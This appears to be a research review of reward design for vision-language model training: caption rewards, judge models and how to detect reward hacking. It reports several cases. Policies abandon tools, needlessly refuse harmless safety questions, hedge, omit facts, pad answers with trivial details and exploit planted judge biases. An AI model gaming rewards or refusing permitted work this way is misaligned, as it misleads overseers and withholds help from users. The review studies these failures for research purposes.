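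*S1-VL* (2026) is a scientific reasoning model that can crop and inspect images with tools. During training, a response that used no tools got a perfect tool score, while one that used tools had to pass extra checks, so the policy stopped using tools altogether. Adding a bonus for using at least one tool fixed this.

### True claims can make a bad caption

Suppose another photograph of the same kitchen shows the toaster on fire, and a caption makes five true claims about the counter and the kettle but doesn't mention the fire. A judge that checks only those claims gives the caption full marks. A judge that also rewards coverage may still penalize omitting the fire no more than omitting a wall socket.

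If a reward adds up separate scores that depend only on the claims, shuffling the sentences leaves the total unchanged, even if a pronoun now comes before the noun it refers to. Repeating a true claim in new words can also raise the total, unless the judge detects the repetition.

Nguyen, Yoon and colleagues (2026) warn in *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning* that a reward based only on objects could produce captions that just list objects. They rely on a KL penalty to keep the captions fluent. They describe this penalty as denser feedback because it applies to every token, but it carries no information about the picture.

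### Reward hacking in Qwen3-VL

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately trained vision-language models on flawed rewards. They used Qwen3-VL with 2, 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters, mostly on safety questions. Each question comes with an image, and the model should answer if the request is harmless and refuse if it is risky. They compared three rewards, all with GRPO:

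- The outcome-only reward uses a label for whether the request is risky and searches the response for phrases of refusal. On risky requests, refusing earns 3 points and answering loses 3. On harmless ones, answering earns 1.5 and refusing loses 1.5.
- The answer-matching reward shrinks those amounts and adds up to 3 points for words that the response shares with a reference answer.
- The evidence reward also gives up to 0.75 points for naming things on a list of what the image shows, about 19 entries long on average. It subtracts up to 1.6 points for content words that appear in neither the list nor the reference answer.

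Despite its name, the outcome-only reward doesn't check whether an answer is correct. It also favours refusal. If the policy thinks a request is risky with probability $q$, refusing pays better when

$$3q - 1.5(1-q) > -3q + 1.5(1-q), \qquad \text{that is, when } q > \tfrac{1}{3}$$

Of the 649 training requests with clear labels, 234 (36%) were risky. A policy that ignored the images and questions would therefore do slightly better by always refusing than by always answering.

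The larger Qwen3-VL-235B then classified each of the trained models' responses as reward hacking or not, using the image, the risk label and the reference answer. Its instructions mostly describe needless refusals and generic answers, so the rates below measure evasion more than hallucination. The test contained 320 requests with clear labels, which Yao and colleagues call clean data.

| Parameters | Outcome only | Answer matching | Answer matching and keyword evidence |
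|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% |

Matching answers helped at every model size. With the smallest model, it removed about 55 of 136 hacked responses. The refusal points alone can't explain this, because refusing is still the better strategy under the second reward once $q$ exceeds 36%. The improvement probably comes from the points for shared words, since a canned refusal to a harmless question earns few of them.

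Adding the keyword evidence raised the rate again. Yao and colleagues attribute this to responses that name objects without using them to answer. The check is a word search, so "there is no kettle" counts as a mention of the kettle. But the increases are only 7 to 11 responses out of 320, and the smallest model's increase has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points if the samples are independent. The rate rose at all four model sizes, which makes the result more convincing, though all four models answered the same requests.

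Hacking became more common when the test included borderline requests, and the smallest model's rates rose to 48.1%, 30.6% and 36.7%. The outcome-only reward encourages this because it gives 2 points for refusing a borderline request and 0.5 for answering it.

Yao and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning creates new failures. In several settings, they find that reward hacking is more common among responses that the training reward scored above the earlier, fine-tuned model's than among responses overall. This doesn't quite prove that the failures are new, because the earlier model's response to the same request may also have been a hack.

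The direct comparisons are better evidence. The judge compared responses from before and after reinforcement learning side by side and scored them on a scale of 0 to 10. With the outcome-only reward, the average score fell by 0.98 points for the smallest model and 0.64 for the largest, and 54.9% of the largest model's responses got worse. With answer matching, the average score rose at every model size, by 0.01 to 0.48 points, but 26.4% to 41.7% of responses still got worse.

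### Algorithms that resist a bad reward

A separate experiment compared GRPO, RLOO and DAPO under an extreme reward. One specific refusal sentence, matched exactly, earned 5 points, any other response containing "sorry" or "cannot" earned 1, and all other responses lost 1. GRPO's hacking rate was 48% to 53% across model sizes, and RLOO's was 67% to 68%. DAPO's rate fell as model size increased, from 67.2% at 2 billion parameters to 48.5% at 4 billion and 45.5% at 8 billion.

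Yao and colleagues recommend GRPO when a reward may be unreliable. However, in the training curves for the smallest model, GRPO raised the reward most slowly and RLOO raised it fastest. GRPO may also be slow to learn a good reward, but this experiment used only a bad one and so could not test that.

### Checking the evidence with a model

On chart questions, the researchers replaced the keyword search with Qwen3-VL-235B, which received the chart and rated the response's claims as grounded, partly grounded or not grounded in it. These ratings contributed +1, +0.25 or −1 to the reward, respectively. Hacking fell to 8.5%, from 10.0% with answer matching alone.

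Yao and colleagues conclude that visual evidence helps only when the verifier is reliable. That is plausible, but although they write that they varied only the verifier, the task also changed, from safety to charts. Running both verifiers on the same questions would show whether the verifier caused the difference. The model that checked the evidence during training is also the one they name as their final judge, so some of the drop could come from the policy learning what that model accepts.

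The study varies what the judge checks but not how training assigns credit, since every reward adds its parts into one number for the whole response. It shows that an extra check can make a reward worse, but it can't show whether assigning that check's points to particular tokens would make hacking more or less common.

### Rewarding coverage as well as accuracy

The five-claim example suggests rewarding a caption for what it covers as well as penalizing it for what it gets wrong. Nguyen and colleagues tested this on InstructBLIP, using PPO and MSCOCO photographs. One reward was the precision of the objects mentioned, and the other was their F1 score.

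| Reward | Precision | Recall | Captions with a hallucinated object |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 72.9 | 71.3 | 60.9% |
| Precision | 93.7 | 20.6 | 14.4% |
| F1 | 93.2 | 70.2 | 17.8% |

When trained with the precision reward, the model learned to leave out most of the picture. With F1, it reached almost the same precision and kept nearly all of its recall, although its captions shrank from 110 tokens to 81. Both rewards give one score per caption, so the recall term in F1 works without scoring parts of the caption separately.

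F1 still pays for some guesses. If a caption names $n$ objects, $t$ of them correctly, and the picture contains $m$, its F1 is $2t/(n+m)$. Naming one more object that is present with probability $p$ raises the expected score when

$$\frac{2(t+p)}{n+m+1} > \frac{2t}{n+m}, \qquad \text{that is, when } p > \frac{t}{n+m}$$

Naming another object raises the expected F1 if the object's chance of being in the image is more than half the current F1. The trained model's precision and recall give an F1 of about 0.80, so the threshold is about 40%, and the model gains by naming an object that has a 45% chance of being there.

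Each result comes from a single training run, and the reward used the same kind of object labels as the test. When the reward used lists from an automatic object detector instead, 22.3% to 25.5% of captions contained a hallucinated object, which is still far below 60.9%. The reward also ignores colours and positions. One of the trained model's captions describes zebras standing on top of each other, which can't be checked against a list of objects.

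*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) covers more kinds of claims. A judge, Gemini-3-Pro-Preview, compares the policy's caption with a reference caption, lists the differences and checks each one against the image. The reward is based on the errors the judge finds, including omissions. GRPO still applies one advantage to the whole caption.

For comparison, the researchers trained the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL captioner on overall scores from the same judge. Hallucinations fell quickly, but the captions became much shorter and missed more facts. On the Capability captioning test, the average F1 fell from 69.5 to 67.9 when the judge had a reference caption and to 65.8 when it didn't. A reward that compares the policy's errors with the reference's raised the average to 71.5.

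Part of the caution may come from the judge's instructions for the overall scores, which were to penalise hallucination more than omission. The weights in *ClaimDiff-RL*'s own reward have a similar effect. They apply to minor, medium and major errors, and omissions are usually medium while false claims are usually major. This table shows errors per caption on 160 pictures, before the researchers added a penalty for vague wording.

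| Weights | Hallucinations | Missing facts |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 2.18 | 0.49 |
| 1, 1.25, 1.6 | 1.60 | 0.76 |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1.32 | 0.92 |

The policy behaves much as the threshold $c/(b+c)$ predicts. When false claims are penalized more heavily relative to omissions, the policy makes fewer false claims and leaves out more.

The model also avoided the choice by hedging, with phrases such as "possibly red" that mention the colour without quite claiming it. Penalising hedges beyond about one per 90 words cut them from 1.75% to 0.89% of words and hardly changed the other errors.

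A policy could also raise its reward by adding trivial details without fixing any errors. If all errors count equally, one version of the reward is 1 minus the ratio of errors to differences listed by the judge. A response with two errors among four differences earns 0.5. If the policy adds four true but trivial details that the reference lacks, and the judge lists them as differences, the reward rises to 0.75.

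Finer rewards also need rules for special cases. *Claim-Level Rubric Rewards for Video Caption Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets precision to zero for a caption with no claims, which could otherwise get full marks because it contains no errors. *ClaimDiff-RL* gives a neutral reward when the judge finds no differences.

Coverage rewards also need an accuracy term. *CCCaption* (2026), which rewards completeness and correctness separately, reports that CapRL's model scored 0.86 points worse on a hallucination test than the model it started from. CCCaption's model improved by 0.38 points, but it started from a different model, and both changes are small.

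### Keeping a score for the whole response

A whole-response score can penalise a response that leaves out a fire or muddles the order, if its judge detects the error. The evidence for combining it with finer scores is encouraging but limited. Adding the whole-picture reward stopped ESREAL's captions from collapsing, and Kim and colleagues' blend gave the best joined text in their figure captions.

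How the two are combined matters. *Beyond Final Answers* (2026) argues that when a trainer simply adds a score for the answer to a score for the reasoning, the model can guess the answer and omit the steps. It proposes a reward that ties them together:

$$R = \begin{cases} a + s\,F & \text{if the answer is correct} \\ 0.3\,s\,F & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

Here $F$ measures how well the steps match a reference, and $a$ and $s$ are weights. The formula gives less reward for good-looking steps when they lead to a wrong answer. But it doesn't prevent rewards for guessing on its own, because a lucky guess with no steps still receives $a$, as it would under simple addition.

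Whole-response judges can also skew the length of answers. LLaVA-RLHF's reward model favoured long answers, while *ClaimDiff-RL*'s overall scores led to short ones. HARMO's length term discourages only short answers. *PRISM* (2026) trains a model to list the instructions another language model has received, and it penalises lists more than 1.5 times as long as the reference or less than half as long.

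### Updating the judge as the policy changes

The judge model that assigns rewards learns from the mistakes of earlier models. Once the policy stops describing objects that aren't in the image, its remaining errors may be ones the judge has rarely seen. To fix this, developers can collect the policy's new responses, have people or a stronger model label them, and retrain the judge before they continue training the policy.

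Text-only experiments show why this could help. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable judges, describes training a model on medical questions, with a judge checking its answers against a list of criteria. With a weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria that were credited wrongly rose from 39% to 65% during training. A strong judge showed no such trend. A judge's error rate can therefore change during training, so measuring it once at the start isn't enough.

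It is hard to predict when a policy will start to exploit a judge's biases. In experiments that planted biases in a judge, policies began to exploit six of the eight biases after 68 to 478 training steps and never exploited the other two. Updating the judge after training would be too late for most of the biases.

A better judge also can't fix bad criteria. Even after training with the strong medical judge, other judges that didn't use the criteria preferred the original model's answers to the trained model's on 78.4% of prompts. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists changing the criteria during training as one possible remedy.

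For images, Lu and colleagues' second round of VCap comes close, but it updated only the reference captions and left the judge itself unchanged.

### Testing with a judge that took no part in training

A second judge can reveal reward hacking, though it doesn't prevent it. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) grades the policy's responses every 20 training steps, once with the training judge and once with a stronger model from another family. A growing gap between the two judges' average scores is a warning sign. For example, if the training judge's average rises from 0.60 to 0.80 while the other judge's rises from 0.50 to 0.55, the gap has grown from 0.10 to 0.25. A judge that is always too generous by the same amount can't cause this growth, because it changes the gap by a constant.

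*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the training judge's verdicts with the unanimous verdicts of three models from different developers. Both apply the same criteria to the same responses, so any difference in their verdicts comes from the judges. This comparison can't detect a mistake that all the judges share.

Studies of vision-language models don't always keep the final judge out of training. Yao and colleagues kept it out for the safety questions but not for the charts. In *ClaimDiff-RL*, Gemini-3-Pro-Preview wrote the reference captions and judged the policy's captions during training. It also counted the errors in the final test, although people wrote the references for that test.

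The researchers compared Gemini's error counts with GPT-5.2's. For hallucinations, the rank correlation between the two was 0.65 on captions written before reinforcement learning, but only 0.45 and 0.46 after training with the two versions of the reward. They suggest that the correlation fell because the remaining errors are subtler and therefore harder to judge. It would also fall if the policy had learned to make errors that Gemini overlooks.

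Three experts also checked about 300 of Gemini's labels and found 87% correct. The audit seems to have covered only errors that Gemini reported, so it couldn't reveal errors that Gemini missed. To tell the two explanations apart, people would have to check the claims that Gemini accepted, in captions from before and after training.
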